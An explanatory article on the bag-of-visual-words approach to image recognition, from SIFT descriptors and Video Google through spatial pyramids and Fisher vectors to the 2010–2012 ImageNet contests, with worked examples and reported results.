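# Bag of visual words: image recognition before convolutional networks, and its replacement

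## Turning image patches into visual words

The bag of visual words describes an image by counting the kinds of small patch in it. A program picks out hundreds or thousands of patches, turns each one into a list of numbers, matches each list to the nearest entry in a fixed vocabulary of typical patches (the "visual words"), and counts how often each word occurs. From about 2003 to 2012, the leading systems for recognising what a photograph shows fed these counts, or a refinement of them, to a simple statistical classifier. In 2012 a convolutional network, a neural network that learns its own image filters from labelled examples, beat the best of these systems by a wide margin in the field's main contest.

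A computer receives a photograph as a grid of brightness values, which are a poor guide to what is in front of the camera. Nearly every value changes when the photographer walks a few steps around a parked car or a cloud passes, and a lamp post may hide a third of the car. In *Object Recognition from Local Scale-Invariant Features*, Lowe (1999) observed that commercial systems of the time relied almost entirely on template matching, which compares a stored picture with every position in the image. That works on a factory line, where lighting and poses are fixed, but when rotation, size, lighting and viewpoint all vary, there are too many templates to try. Small patches were meant to ease these difficulties, since hiding one part of an object leaves the patches on the other parts unchanged.

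Visual words served two recognition tasks. One is finding a particular object again, such as the same clock in another scene of a film, and the other is naming an object's category. *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints* (Csurka, Dance and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the difference with two differently shaped cups, which a system for the first task should tell apart and a system for the second should put in the same class. Categorization is harder in one respect, because members of a category need not have any identical patches in common.

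### Describing one patch

A local descriptor is a list of numbers that summarises the appearance of one patch. Most of this work used the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT). Lowe's 1999 version of the descriptor had 160 numbers. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) describes the standard 128-number form in full.

The first step is to choose patches that can be found again in a second photograph of the same thing. Lowe's program blurs the image by increasing amounts, subtracts each blurred copy from the next, and looks for points where the difference is higher or lower than at all 26 neighbours in position and degree of blur. The blur level at which a point stands out sets the size of its patch, so a detail seen from twice as far away produces a patch half as wide with the same content. The program then finds the dominant direction of brightness change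 in the patch and measures everything relative to it, so rotating the image does not change the measurements. An image of 500 by 500 pixels gives about 2,000 points.

The program then describes the patch with 128 numbers. It measures how strongly the brightness changes, and in which direction, at each point in a 16 by 16 array across the patch. It divides the array into a 4 by 4 grid of cells and builds a histogram for each cell, with one bin for each of eight compass directions. It adds the strength of the change at each point to the bin for its direction. The 16 cells have eight bins each, which gives the 128 numbers.

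The descriptor does not change when an image is uniformly brightened, because adding a constant to every pixel leaves the differences between pixels the same. A change of contrast multiplies every pixel by a constant, which multiplies all 128 numbers by the same amount. Lowe removes this effect by scaling the list to length one. If the descriptor had two numbers instead of 128, a patch at (3, 4) and the same patch at double contrast, (6, 8), would both become (0.6, 0.8). Small shifts also have little effect, since a sample can move by up to four positions and still fall in the same cell.

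The descriptor tolerates only limited changes in viewpoint. In Lowe's tests against a database of 40,000 descriptors, more than half the points were still matched correctly when a flat surface was turned 50 degrees away from the camera, but solid objects allow much less rotation. The tests also supported dividing each patch into a grid of cells, since a single direction histogram for the whole patch was very poor at telling patches apart.

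### From descriptors to a histogram

Comparing two photographs with 2,000 descriptors each means checking four million pairs, and a film has thousands of frames. A vocabulary, which is a fixed set of typical descriptors, avoids these pairwise comparisons. A program assigns every descriptor in advance to one of these numbered "words", and two patches match if they have the same word number.

Researchers usually built the vocabulary with k-means clustering. It starts with k centres placed at random among a large sample of descriptors. Each descriptor joins its nearest centre, each centre moves to the average of the descriptors that joined it, and the two steps repeat until nothing changes. For example, four descriptors might be the single numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10, with centres starting at 1 and 2. At first, only the 1 joins the first centre. The other three join the second, which moves to their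 average, 7. The 2 is now nearer to the first centre and joins it, and the centres settle at 1.5 and 9.5, which become the two visual words.

Csurka and colleagues pointed out that k-means can stop at a grouping that is only locally the best, and that somebody has to choose k. They dealt with both problems by running it from many starting points with several values of k and keeping the vocabulary that classified images most accurately. They weren't interested in whether the clusters were "correct" in any other sense.

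Counting is the last step. Suppose a vocabulary has three words with centres A = (9, 1), B = (1, 9) and C = (5, 5), where the first number stands for horizontal brightness change and the second for vertical. An image yields six patches:

| Patch | Nearest word |
|---|---|
| (8, 1) | A |
| (9, 2) | A |
| (8, 2) | A |
| (2, 8) | B |
| (1, 9) | B |
| (5, 6) | C |

The bag of visual words for this image is the histogram (3, 2, 1), or (0.50, 0.33, 0.17) as proportions. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, an image with 2,000 patches gives a list of 1,000 numbers, and so does an image of any other size. The list does not record where each patch was in the image or how far it was from the centre of its word.

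Both the clustering and the counting predate 2003. In *Local Features and Kernels for Classification of Texture and Object Categories* (2007), Zhang, Marszałek and colleagues trace the idea to work on texture, where researchers clustered the repeated elements of a surface, which they called textons, and told materials apart by their texton histograms. A texture can be recognized without its layout because it looks much the same all over, but it was far less obvious that this would work for objects. Zhang and colleagues explain the success by analogy with text: the word "goalkeeper" suggests a sports report wherever it appears on the page, and a patch that looks like an eye suggests a face. In *Theory of keyblock-based image retrieval* (2002), Zhu, Rao and Zhang had already built a codebook of image "keywords" and searched pictures with methods borrowed from text, but their keyblocks were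 plain square windows with none of SIFT's tolerance to changes of view.

### Searching a film for an object

Sivic and Zisserman combined tolerant descriptors with text search in *Video Google* (2003). A user outlines an object in one frame of a film, and the program returns a ranked list of other frames that contain it. To design it, Sivic and Zisserman asked what the equivalent of each standard part of a text search engine would be for images.

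*Video Google* used two kinds of region, both elliptical to follow the distortion that a slanted view produces. One kind centres on corner-like points, and the other consists of blobs that contrast sharply with their surroundings, such as a dark window in a grey wall. A single frame held about 1,600 regions, each with a 128-number SIFT descriptor. The method tracked regions across video frames, discarded those that did not last more than three frames, and averaged the descriptors of each remaining region to reduce noise. It then ran k-means on about 200,000 averaged descriptors from 48 shots of *Run Lola Run*, roughly a tenth of the film. The two kinds of region had separate vocabularies, with about 6,000 words for the corners and 10,000 for the blobs.

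Raw counts give too much influence to words that turn up everywhere. Text search corrects this with a weighting known as tf-idf, for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", and Sivic and Zisserman took it over unchanged. The weight of a word in a frame is

weight = (n / T) × log(N / D)

where n is the number of times the word occurs in the frame, T is the total number of words in the frame, N is the number of frames in the database and D is the number of frames that contain the word. (The 2003 text defines D as the word's total number of occurrences. The definition here is the one that Sivic and Zisserman, in *Efficient visual search of videos cast as text retrieval*, gave in the longer journal version.)

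If word A appears in 900 of 1,000 frames, B in 100 and C in 10, the weights for the toy image with the histogram (3, 2, 1) are about 0.02, 0.33 and 0.33, using base-10 logarithms. Word A, the most frequent in the image, now has almost no weight, and one C counts as much as two Bs. The program compares two frames by the cosine of the angle between their weighted lists, which is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when the frames share no words.

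A stop list deletes words outright, as text search engines delete "the" and "an". "Video Google" dropped the most common 5% of visual words and the rarest 10%. The remaining words go into an inverted file, which lists every frame where each word occurs, like the index of a book. A query then reads only the entries for its own words. Searching about 4,000 frames took 0.1 seconds on a 2 GHz Pentium.

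The ranking so far ignores where patches lie in the image, so Sivic and Zisserman add a final step that uses some of this information. For each matched patch, the program takes the 15 nearest matches around it and counts each one that also lies close by in the retrieved frame as a vote for that frame. It then discards patches with no votes and ranks the frames by their votes.

*Video Google* tested the weighting separately on 164 frames showing 19 locations in *Run Lola Run*, using each whole frame in turn as a query for the others from the same place. The score, the mean normalised rank, is 0 when all the right frames come first and 0.5 when the order is random. Tf-idf scored 0.0132, plain word frequencies 0.0153, and binary weights, which record only whether a word is present, 0.0165. In a list of 164 frames, a correct frame therefore sat on average about 2.2 places lower than in a perfect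 ranking with tf-idf, and about 2.7 places lower with binary weights. Tf-idf helped only a little, and the paper calls the average differences not very significant. Using both kinds of region helped more, since with tf-idf the corners alone scored 0.0209 and the blobs alone 0.0196.

Results were perfect for 17 of the 19 locations. The failures involved stretches of pavement where the detectors found few regions in common. In one pair of frames with more than 500 regions each, only two regions corresponded. The results slightly overstate the method's accuracy because the vocabulary was built from the same 48 shots and its size was chosen using the same frames.

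The journal version has a harder test, using six objects marked by hand throughout *Groundhog Day*. It scores by average precision, where 1 means that every correct shot is ranked ahead of every wrong one. Weighted word counts alone averaged 0.58. Direct comparison of descriptors, with no vocabulary, averaged 0.56, so forcing patches into words had not measurably reduced accuracy. The spatial check raised the score to 0.72. A query took 0.82 seconds, compared with about 500 for direct comparison, though a better search method than the simple one used for direct comparison would have narrowed the gap. The best score came with a vocabulary of 16,000 words. With 1,600 words it fell to 0.49, because unlike patches shared a word, and with 80,000 it fell to 0.53, because noise scattered views of the same patch across different words.

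It was less clear whether a vocabulary learned from one set of images would work on another. In 2003 Sivic and Zisserman applied the *Run Lola Run* words unchanged to *Groundhog Day*. For the query they illustrated, 53 of the 73 frames returned were correct, and the first mistake came at rank 27. They took this as a sign of the vocabulary's expressive power but declined to call it universal. When they later searched *Groundhog Day* for the six objects with words learned from *Casablanca*, average precision was 0.31, against 0.71 with words from *Groundhog Day*. Joining the two vocabularies raised it to 0.69. *Casablanca* is in black and white, but the system used monochrome frames throughout, so colour cannot explain the drop. The words seem to have been partly specific to the footage they were learned from.

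### Naming the category

Csurka and colleagues, at Xerox Research Centre Europe, gave a classifier the same kind of histogram, which they called a bag of keypoints. Their system didn't record the patches' positions, unlike the main alternative at the time, which modeled an object as a few parts in a typical arrangement. Using histograms avoided two drawbacks of those models, which could take days of computing to learn several categories from half a dozen parts each and needed side and rear views of cars sorted into separate sets.

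Their collection had 1,776 photographs in seven classes: 792 faces, 216 phones, 201 cars, 150 buildings, 150 trees, 142 books and 125 bikes. The detector found about 640,000 patches in them. They clustered a random sample of 5,000 patches from each class so that the classes with the busiest images wouldn't dominate the vocabulary. They chose a vocabulary of 1,000 words because increasing it to 2,500 improved accuracy only slightly.

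They tried two classifiers. Naive Bayes, a standard method for classifying text, estimates from the training images how often each word occurs in each class, then treats the words in a new image as independent draws. Suppose words A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the patches in car images and 20%, 30% and 50% of those in tree images. For the toy histogram (3, 2, 1), the car score is 0.5³ × 0.3² × 0.2 and the tree score is 0.2³ × 0.3² × 0.5. If both classes are equally common, car comes out about six times as likely as tree. In real images the words are not independent, partly because neighbouring patches often overlap.

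The other classifier was a support vector machine, or SVM. It treats each histogram as a point in a space with one dimension per word and looks for a flat boundary between two classes. If many boundaries separate the training images, the SVM picks the one with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training point. If none separates them completely, it allows some points on the wrong side, at a penalty. In its linear form, the SVM gives every word a positive or negative weight. The program multiplies each count by its weight, adds the products and a constant, and uses the sign of the total to choose the class. For seven classes, the authors trained seven SVMs, each to separate one class from the other six, and chose the class whose SVM gave the highest output.

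The classifiers were tested by ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the images, testing on the rest, and rotating until every image had been tested. Naive Bayes misclassified 28% of the images and the linear SVM 15%. Faces make up 45% of the collection, so always answering "face" would give an error rate of about 55%, which is a better baseline than the 86% expected from guessing evenly among the seven classes.

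The large share of faces also widens the gap between the two classifiers. The SVM got 98% of faces right and naive Bayes 76%, which accounts for about four fifths of the SVM's net gain in correctly classified images. The SVM did worse than naive Bayes on phones, with 55% right against 70%, and labelled a third of them as faces. The authors attribute this to the number of faces in the training set. If each class counts equally, their tables give error rates of about 30% for naive Bayes and 22% for the SVM, so the SVM still does better, but by a smaller margin.

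Zhang and colleagues reached 94.3% accuracy on the same seven classes, compared with 82.0% for another 2004 version of the Xerox method. They combined two patch detectors with two descriptors and replaced the linear SVM with one that compares whole distributions of patches. Each image had its own 40 clusters instead of a shared vocabulary. With a shared vocabulary and a simpler set of patches, changing only the SVM's measure of similarity still raised accuracy from 79.8% to 89.2%.

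Csurka and colleagues had reported as a strength that the Xerox system classified some images correctly even though most of the patches lay on the background. The classifier might have learned to disregard the background, or it might have used it to identify the category, since cars tend to stand on roads. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a different collection, where annotators had drawn boxes around the objects. On the easier of its two test sets, background patches alone were often enough to identify the category. On the harder set, which came from a web search, they were much less useful, and close to worthless for bicycles. Adding background patches to object patches never gave better results than using object patches alone. Most of the useful information therefore came from the objects, but scenery could still contribute to a high score on a particular collection.

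Csurka and colleagues warned that their visual words need not have a repeatable meaning, such as "eye" or "car wheel", and that no vocabulary was obviously the best. In the film vocabularies, too, some of the clusters that Sivic and Zisserman illustrate show something specific, such as a printed letter or an eye, but others are just corners or blobs.

Csurka and colleagues also expected that, with more categories, the appearance of unordered patches would not be enough and the classifier would need geometric information. Zhang and colleagues soon tested their system on a collection of 101 categories, with 30 training images for each. Its accuracy was only 53.9%, though this was the best result they knew of at the time. More had changed than the number of categories, but some of the lowest scores were for objects that people recognize by their outline, such as anchors.

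## Adding position and finer statistics: spatial pyramids and Fisher vectors

Between 2006 and 2010, researchers found ways to restore some of the information that a word histogram discards. Spatial pyramids add rough position by counting words separately in different parts of the image. Fisher vectors record how many patches are assigned to each word and how those patches deviate from it.

### Counting words region by region

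The obvious way to add position is to cut the image into a grid and build one histogram per cell, as SIFT does inside a single patch. A coarse grid captures little of the layout, but with a fine grid, two photographs get different histograms if an object has moved slightly. In *Beyond Bags of Features*, Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce (2006) avoided choosing a single grid by combining histograms from the whole image, a 2 by 2 grid and a 4 by 4 grid.

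To compare two images, their program takes each word in each cell and keeps the smaller of the two counts. The total of these minimums is the histogram intersection. It equals the number of patches in one image that can pair off with a patch in the other that has the same word and lies in the same cell. A pair that shares a small cell also shares the larger cells around it, so simply adding the three totals would count it three times. The program instead gives a pair full credit if it matches on the finest grid, half if it matches only in the same quadrant, and a quarter if it matches only somewhere in the image. If I₀, I₁ and I₂ are the intersections for 1, 4 and 16 cells, this works out as

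similarity = ¼ I₀ + ¼ I₁ + ½ I₂

If the pyramid has only two levels, the whole image and its four quadrants, each level has a weight of ½. Suppose the vocabulary has a single word, which occurs twice in the top left quadrant of one image, and once in the top left and once in the bottom right of another. Both occurrences match over the whole image, so I₀ = 2, but only one matches within a quadrant, so I₁ = 1. The similarity is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5, compared with 2 for two images with identical layouts. An ordinary bag of visual words would give both pairs of images the same score.

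The weighting came from Grauman and Darrell, who laid grids over the space of descriptors and ignored position. Lazebnik and colleagues instead laid the grids over the image and kept ordinary k-means words for appearance. The program multiplies each cell's histogram by its weight and joins the results into one list, which has 4,200 numbers for a vocabulary of 200 words and 21 cells. The SVM uses the intersection of two such lists as its "kernel", a measure of similarity, and classifies a new image by comparing it with selected training images.

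Lazebnik and colleagues also computed SIFT descriptors for 16 by 16 pixel patches on a regular grid, one every 8 pixels, instead of at points that stood out. Sky, calm water and road surfaces have few such points but are useful for recognising a scene.

They tested the method on fifteen kinds of scene, on the 101 object categories of Caltech-101, and on bicycles and people in a collection from Graz. These are the results with 200 words:

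| Collection | Whole image only | With 2 × 2 and 4 × 4 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen scenes | 72.2% | 81.1% |
| Caltech-101 | 41.2% | 64.6% |
| Graz, bicycles | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| Graz, people | 79.5% | 82.3% |

The scene and Caltech-101 figures are average accuracies per class. The Graz figures are detection rates at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent.

On the scenes, most of the gain came from the 4 by 4 grid, which reached 79.4% on its own. A finer 8 by 8 grid alone dropped to 77.2% because its cells were too small to contain many matches, but a pyramid that included it still scored 80.7%. Combining levels therefore protected the system against a badly chosen grid. Doubling the vocabulary to 400 words added 2.6 points without the grids and only 0.3 with them. The system labelled 99% of suburbs correctly but only 60% of living rooms, which it tended to confuse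 with other rooms.

The jump on Caltech-101 took the system well past the 53.9% that Zhang and colleagues had reached without using position. However, the collection suits a method based on layout, because most of its objects fill the centre of the picture with little clutter around them. Some images had also been rotated artificially, which left telltale corners, and the system classified 97.6% of the minarets, one of the affected categories, correctly. Lazebnik and colleagues also tried replacing the SIFT words with just 16 kinds of edge point, defined by direction and scale. These gave 15.5% without position and 54.0% with a four-level pyramid, about the same as Zhang and colleagues' result. A system could evidently overcome much of the difficulty of Caltech-101 by learning where each object's edges usually fall in the frame.

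Graz was harder for the pyramid, since an image labelled "person" might show a distant pedestrian or a close-up of a head. The pyramid gained three or four points there, while results typically varied by two or three points between random choices of training images. Zhang and colleagues had scored 92.0% on the bicycles and 88.0% on the people without a grid. Lazebnik and colleagues saw their method as a way to recognise the overall scene and so guide a search for objects, since a picture of a highway probably contains a car and not a toaster. They did not recommend it for finding objects in general.

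### Describing how patches differ from their word

A pyramid still treats all patches with the same word as identical. A larger vocabulary would separate them, but assigning patches to words takes longer as the vocabulary grows. Verbeek (2015) estimates in the lecture *Fisher Vector image representation* that matching 10,000 descriptors of roughly 100 numbers each against 1,000 words takes about a billion multiplications per image. More words also leave more of the histogram empty. The alternative is to keep a small vocabulary and record more about the patches that belong to each word.

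Perronnin and Dance (2007), in *Fisher Kernels on Visual Vocabularies for Image Categorization*, did this with a Gaussian mixture model, a probability distribution made by adding several bell curves. Each curve plays the part of a visual word. It has a weight w, which is the share of all descriptors it accounts for, and a mean μ and a spread σ in each dimension. An algorithm called expectation-maximization fits the curves to a large sample of descriptors. It works much like k-means, except that a descriptor can belong partly to several words. If u_k(x) is the height of curve k at descriptor x, the share of x that belongs to word k is

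γ(k) = w_k u_k(x) / Σ_j w_j u_j(x)

The Fisher vector describes an image by how the mixture would have to change to fit that image's descriptors better. It is based on the gradient of the log-likelihood, the derivatives of the descriptors' log-probability with respect to each weight, mean and spread. If the entry for a mean is positive, increasing that mean slightly would make the descriptors more probable. If an image's descriptors follow the mixture exactly, every entry is close to zero.

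The formula for the means takes two steps. The log of a single bell curve contains the term −(x − μ)²/2σ², whose derivative with respect to μ is (x − μ)/σ². In a mixture, a descriptor influences word k only in proportion to its share, so the derivative becomes γ(k)(x − μ_k)/σ_k². These values are not comparable between words, because narrow curves give large derivatives and wide ones small. The second step therefore divides each derivative by its typical size under the model, the square root of a quantity called the Fisher information. For a mean this is about √w_k/σ_k. Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues (2013), in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, give the results for all three kinds of parameter, here averaged over an image's T descriptors:

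weight term = 1/(T√w_k) × Σ [γ_t(k) − w_k]

mean term = 1/(T√w_k) × Σ γ_t(k) (x_t − μ_k)/σ_k

spread term = 1/(T√(2w_k)) × Σ γ_t(k) [(x_t − μ_k)²/σ_k² − 1]

The scaling assumes that each descriptor belongs almost entirely to one word. This is only roughly true. In one set of photographs, a little over 70% of descriptors had at least half their share in a single word. The approximation still seems harmless, because estimating the scale from data instead gave slightly lower accuracy.

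The bag of visual words is a special case of the Fisher vector. Adding up the shares for word k and dividing by T gives the proportion of the image's patches that belong to that word. The weight term is this proportion minus the expected proportion w_k, divided by √w_k. If every patch belongs wholly to one word, the weight terms are the ordinary histogram, shifted and rescaled by constants. The Fisher vector adds the other two terms.

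For example, let descriptors be single numbers, and let the vocabulary have two words with means 0 and 10, spreads of 1 and equal weights. Three images have three patches each:

| Descriptors | Counts | Mean term, first word | Spread term, first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, −0.5, 10 | 2, 1 | −0.47 | −0.50 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 10 | 2, 1 | +0.47 | −0.50 |
| −2, 2, 10 | 2, 1 | 0 | +2.00 |

The first mean term is (−0.5 − 0.5)/(3 × √0.5), or about −0.47. All three images have the same histogram, so no classifier could use word counts to tell them apart. The mean term separates the first two. In the third image the deviations cancel in the mean, but the spread term is large because both patches lie more than one standard deviation from the centre.

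With D numbers per descriptor and K words, each word has D mean terms, D spread terms and one weight term, so the full vector has (2D + 1)K entries. Sánchez and colleagues first reduced SIFT descriptors from 128 numbers to 64 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds uncorrelated directions in the data and keeps those with the most variation. This suits the mixture, which treats the numbers in a descriptor as uncorrelated within each word. Without PCA, their average precision fell from 61.8% to 54.5%. With 64 numbers and 256 words, the vector has 33,024 entries, compared with 256 for a histogram.

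Perronnin and Dance reported that a vocabulary learned from one set of categories worked on another with no significant loss in performance. Sivic and Zisserman had seen a large drop when they moved a vocabulary between films, although they were looking for particular objects rather than categories.

### Square roots and lengths

Perronnin, Sánchez and Mensink (2010), in *Improving the Fisher Kernel for Large-Scale Image Classification*, acknowledged that the richer description had not yet proved better than word counts in practice. They changed this with two simple rescalings and a spatial pyramid. Their main test was PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of about 10,000 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. With only SIFT descriptors and a linear classifier, the changes raised average precision, averaged over the classes, from 47.9% to 58.3%.

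One rescaling takes the square root of each entry's absolute value and keeps the sign, so 9 becomes 3 and −4 becomes −2. This reduces the influence of repeated patches. A brick wall can produce hundreds of near-identical descriptors, and the formulas add them up as if each were independent evidence. Overlapping patches make the problem worse, so Sánchez and colleagues tested the rescaling with and without overlap. On VOC 2007, it added 1.8 points when patches of 24 by 24 pixels lay side by side and 4.5 points when there was a patch every 4 pixels. The square root also helps when there are many words and few patches for each, since a few large entries would otherwise dominate any comparison between images.

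The other rescaling divides the whole vector by its length. It was originally meant to correct for background. Descriptors that are typical of photographs in general contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so an image that is only one-fifth distinctive has a vector about a fifth as long as if the whole image were distinctive. Scaling to length one removes this difference, so a small object and a large one can get similar vectors. Sánchez and colleagues found that the step helped more on images cropped tightly around one object, although these have less background to correct for. It raised the score from 57.2% to 64.4% for cropped images, and from 59.8% to 61.8% for whole images. They concluded that the result favoured a more general explanation, that linear classifiers work better on high-dimensional vectors when these are all scaled to the same length.

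Sánchez and colleagues also measured each change separately. Their version without any of the three scored 49.6%. Square roots alone raised this by 8.3 points, length scaling alone by 4.6 and the pyramid alone by 1.9. All three together reached 61.8%. This was higher than the 2010 figure, probably because they sampled patches more densely and used a different pyramid, made of the whole image and three horizontal stripes. The pyramid's small gain is closer to the result on Graz than to the one on Caltech-101.

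The choice of statistics mattered more. With 256 words and both rescalings, the weight terms alone scored 46.9%, the mean terms 57.9% and the spread terms 59.6%. Means and spreads together scored 61.8%, and adding the weights did not change the score. Later systems therefore often left out the counts, which were all that the original bag of visual words recorded.

Sánchez and colleagues tested whether the Fisher vector did better only because it was longer. They gave the histogram about 32,000 words, which made it as long as the Fisher vector with 256 words, and it scored 56.7%, still five points lower. When both were only about 500 numbers long, the histogram did slightly better. The Fisher vector also did better at equal length on Caltech-256, which has 256 object categories, and on SUN 397, which has 397 kinds of scene. On SUN 397, with 50 training images per class, it classified 43.3%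 of images correctly using SIFT alone, compared with 38.0% for an earlier system that combined 12 types of feature.

### Why a linear classifier is enough

The winners of the VOC contests in 2007 and 2008 used many types of descriptor and non-linear SVMs, which compare images through a kernel. Training time for non-linear SVMs grows between the square and the cube of the number of images. For linear SVMs it grows only roughly in proportion to the number of images, but they are less accurate on plain histograms.

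Verbeek's lecture explains why the Fisher vector suffers less from this. Before the rescalings, an image's vector is a sum of contributions from its patches, so a linear classifier's score is a sum of one score per patch. With a histogram, every patch assigned to a given word adds the same amount to the score. If the descriptor is a single number, a plot of the patch score against it is a staircase with one flat step per word. With a Fisher vector, the classifier has separate weights for the deviation from the word's centre and for the square of that deviation, so each flat step becomes a parabola. With the same number of words, these parabolas can follow the true boundary between classes much more closely.

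The square root, a non-linear operation, also helps. Multiplying the square roots of two histograms entry by entry and adding up the products gives the Hellinger kernel, one of the non-linear similarities in use at the time. Taking the square root when describing the image therefore does part of what a non-linear classifier would do, and it adds almost no computation.

### Comparing the encodings on equal terms

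By 2011 several groups had published replacements for the histogram, each tested with its own descriptors, classifier and tuning. Chatfield, Lempitsky and colleagues (2011), in *The devil is in the details*, reimplemented the main ones with the same dense SIFT descriptors and the same SVM training. They used a pyramid of eight regions for all of them on VOC 2007. With patches every 3 pixels, the scores were:

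| Encoding | What it records | Words | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | Count of nearest words | 25,000 | 55.30% |
| Kernel codebook | Counts shared among nearby words | 25,000 | 56.26% |
| Locality-constrained linear | Each patch as a mix of its five nearest words | 25,000 | 57.27% |
| Super vector | Counts and mean deviations | 1,024 | 58.16% |
| Fisher vector | Mean deviations and spreads | 256 | 61.69% |

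The histogram and the kernel codebook used a non-linear similarity called chi-squared, which raised the histogram's score with 4,000 words from 46.54% with a plain linear SVM to 53.42%. The two encodings that record deviations still scored higher than those that only assign patches to words. The Fisher vector also had the highest accuracy on Caltech-101, at 77.8% compared with about 74% for the histogram.

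Chatfield and colleagues nevertheless found a smaller advantage on VOC than the original papers had suggested. The published score for the super vector was 64.0%, almost six points higher than they measured. Its developers told them that the published system had included steps missing from the paper, among them second-order statistics like those of the Fisher vector. Details outside the encoding could matter as much as the encoding. Adding mirror images of the training photographs raised the locality-constrained method's score from 57.27% to 59.74%, a bigger gain than the method's lead over the histogram. Sampling a patch every 2 pixels instead of every 5 raised the histogram's score by 2.2 points.

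Whether Fisher vectors are faster to compute than histograms depends on how each is implemented. Sánchez and colleagues estimated that their Fisher vector was about 128 times faster than their best histogram, because it used 128 times fewer words. That histogram divided each patch among several words, which required comparing the patch with every word. Chatfield and colleagues computed a plain histogram in half a second per image, using an approximate search for the nearest word. Their Fisher vector took about nine seconds, though its code was less optimised.

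A single Fisher vector pipeline was also not the most accurate system when training images were scarce. In the 2010 VOC contest, Xerox's entry came ninth among systems limited to the official training images, scoring 61.2% against the winner's 73.8%. Sánchez, Perronnin and Mensink report in *Improved Fisher Vector for Large Scale Image Classification* that the system did much better in the part of the contest that allowed outside data. Its score rose to 68.3% when they added about a million photographs from Flickr groups, using the group names as labels.

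## The ImageNet contests of 2010 to 2012

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) was a yearly contest that began in 2010. It was far larger than VOC 2007, with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. An entry using Fisher vectors won in 2011, and a convolutional network beat Fisher vectors by about ten percentage points in 2012.

### A thousand classes and five guesses

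*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built the collection. They took categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, and typed the names into image search engines in several languages. Paid workers then voted on whether each picture showed the object. A hand check of 1,500 test images found five labelling mistakes. No category in the contest contained another, so "dog" and "Great Dane" could not both be included.

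Each photograph has one label, even if it shows several things. The contest therefore allowed five guesses per image, so that a program would not lose marks for naming an object that is present but unlabelled (ImageNet, 2011). If a picture labelled "strawberry" shows strawberries in a bowl, a program can guess both "bowl" and "strawberry" and still be right. The top-5 error is the share of test images for which none of the five guesses matches the label. Random guessing would give 99.5%. The organisers also tried counting only the first guess, and giving a smaller penalty for near misses such as the wrong breed of dog, but all three measures ranked the teams in the same order.

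The test set had 150,000 images in 2010 and 100,000 in 2011 and 2012, so chance had little effect on the scores. The 99.9% confidence intervals for the leading 2012 entries extend no more than about half a percentage point either way. Comparisons between years are less exact, because the organisers changed 321 of the classes in 2011 and replaced another 90 with dog breeds in 2012.

### Fitting Fisher vectors into memory

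NEC-UIUC, a team from NEC Labs, the University of Illinois and Rutgers, won in 2010 with an error of 28.2%. It used SIFT and local binary patterns, which record whether each of a pixel's neighbours is brighter than it is, and encoded these features in two ways for an SVM. Xerox came second with Fisher vectors, at 33.6%. In ImageNet's published results for that year, an NEC-UIUC entry with only one of the two encodings had an error of 34.6%, so the winners' lead seems to have come from combining them.

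Perronnin and Sánchez won the 2011 contest for Xerox with compressed Fisher vectors. Compression mattered because it allowed much longer vectors. Russakovsky and colleagues list Xerox's error as 25.8%, compared with 31.0% for a team from Amsterdam and Trento.

Longer vectors help most when there is a lot of training data. Sánchez and Perronnin, in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, compared vocabularies of 16 and 256 words, which give vectors of 2,048 and 32,768 numbers. On 1,000 ImageNet classes, the larger vocabulary raised top-5 accuracy from 32.7% to 46.2%. On ten classes it added less than a point, though five guesses among ten classes leave little room for improvement. A second test, on 18 classes of Flickr photographs, avoids that problem. There, the larger vocabulary added 4.8 points of average precision with 100 training images per class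 and 11.2 points with the full set of almost a million images.

Sánchez and Perronnin wanted to use vectors of 524,288 numbers for each type of descriptor. At four bytes per number, that is 2 MB per image and about 2.8 terabytes for the whole 2010 collection of about 1.4 million training, validation and test images. Even with vectors half as long, their machine could keep only one of its 16 processing units busy because it spent most of its time reading from disk.

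Product quantization shrinks the vectors by using the visual-word idea a second time. The program cuts each Fisher vector into groups of eight numbers. For each group, k-means finds 256 typical sets of values, and the program stores only the index of the nearest set, which takes one byte instead of the 32 bytes needed for the original eight numbers.

For a smaller example, take the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8), cut it into two pairs, and let the typical values for each pair be:

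1. (0, 0)
2. (1, 0)
3. (0, 1)
4. (1, 1)

The program stores the vector as "2, 3" and reads it back as (1, 0, 0, 1). Two lists of four entries can represent 4 × 4 = 16 different vectors. Each extra group multiplies the number of possible vectors but adds only one more short list to learn. A single list of typical whole vectors would be impractical because, at one bit per number, a vector of 65,536 numbers would need 2 to the power of 65,536 entries.

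Sánchez and colleagues used vectors of that length on the 2010 data, and product quantization cut the training set from 310 GB to 9.6 GB. Some visual words have no patches in a given image, so their entries are all zero. Skipping these entries reduced the total to 6.3 GB. The training program could then hold the whole compressed set in memory, decompressing one image at a time and discarding the decompressed copy after use.

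On vectors of 4,096 numbers, which were short enough to test with and without compression, compression lowered top-5 accuracy from 64.2% to 62.1%. The long vectors were too big to test uncompressed, but they reached 72.0% with the 32-fold compression and 73.1% with a milder, eightfold version, both much better than the short uncompressed vectors.

Sánchez and Perronnin achieved an error rate of 25.7% on the 2010 data, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner. They used the full-length vectors, 10,000 patches per image, and both SIFT and colour descriptors. Training took about three and a half days per descriptor type on one 16-processor machine.

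### The result in 2012

ImageNet (2012) published the following errors. Except for SuperVision, the table gives only each team's best entry.

| Team | Top-5 error | Image description |
|---|---|---|
| SuperVision, with extra training data | 15.3% | Convolutional networks |
| SuperVision | 16.4% | Convolutional networks |
| ISI, University of Tokyo | 26.2% | Fisher vectors from four kinds of descriptor |
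| Oxford | 27.0% | Fisher vectors, with object detectors |
| XRCE/INRIA | 27.1% | Fisher vectors of about a million numbers |
| Amsterdam | 29.6% | Fisher vectors with several colour descriptors |

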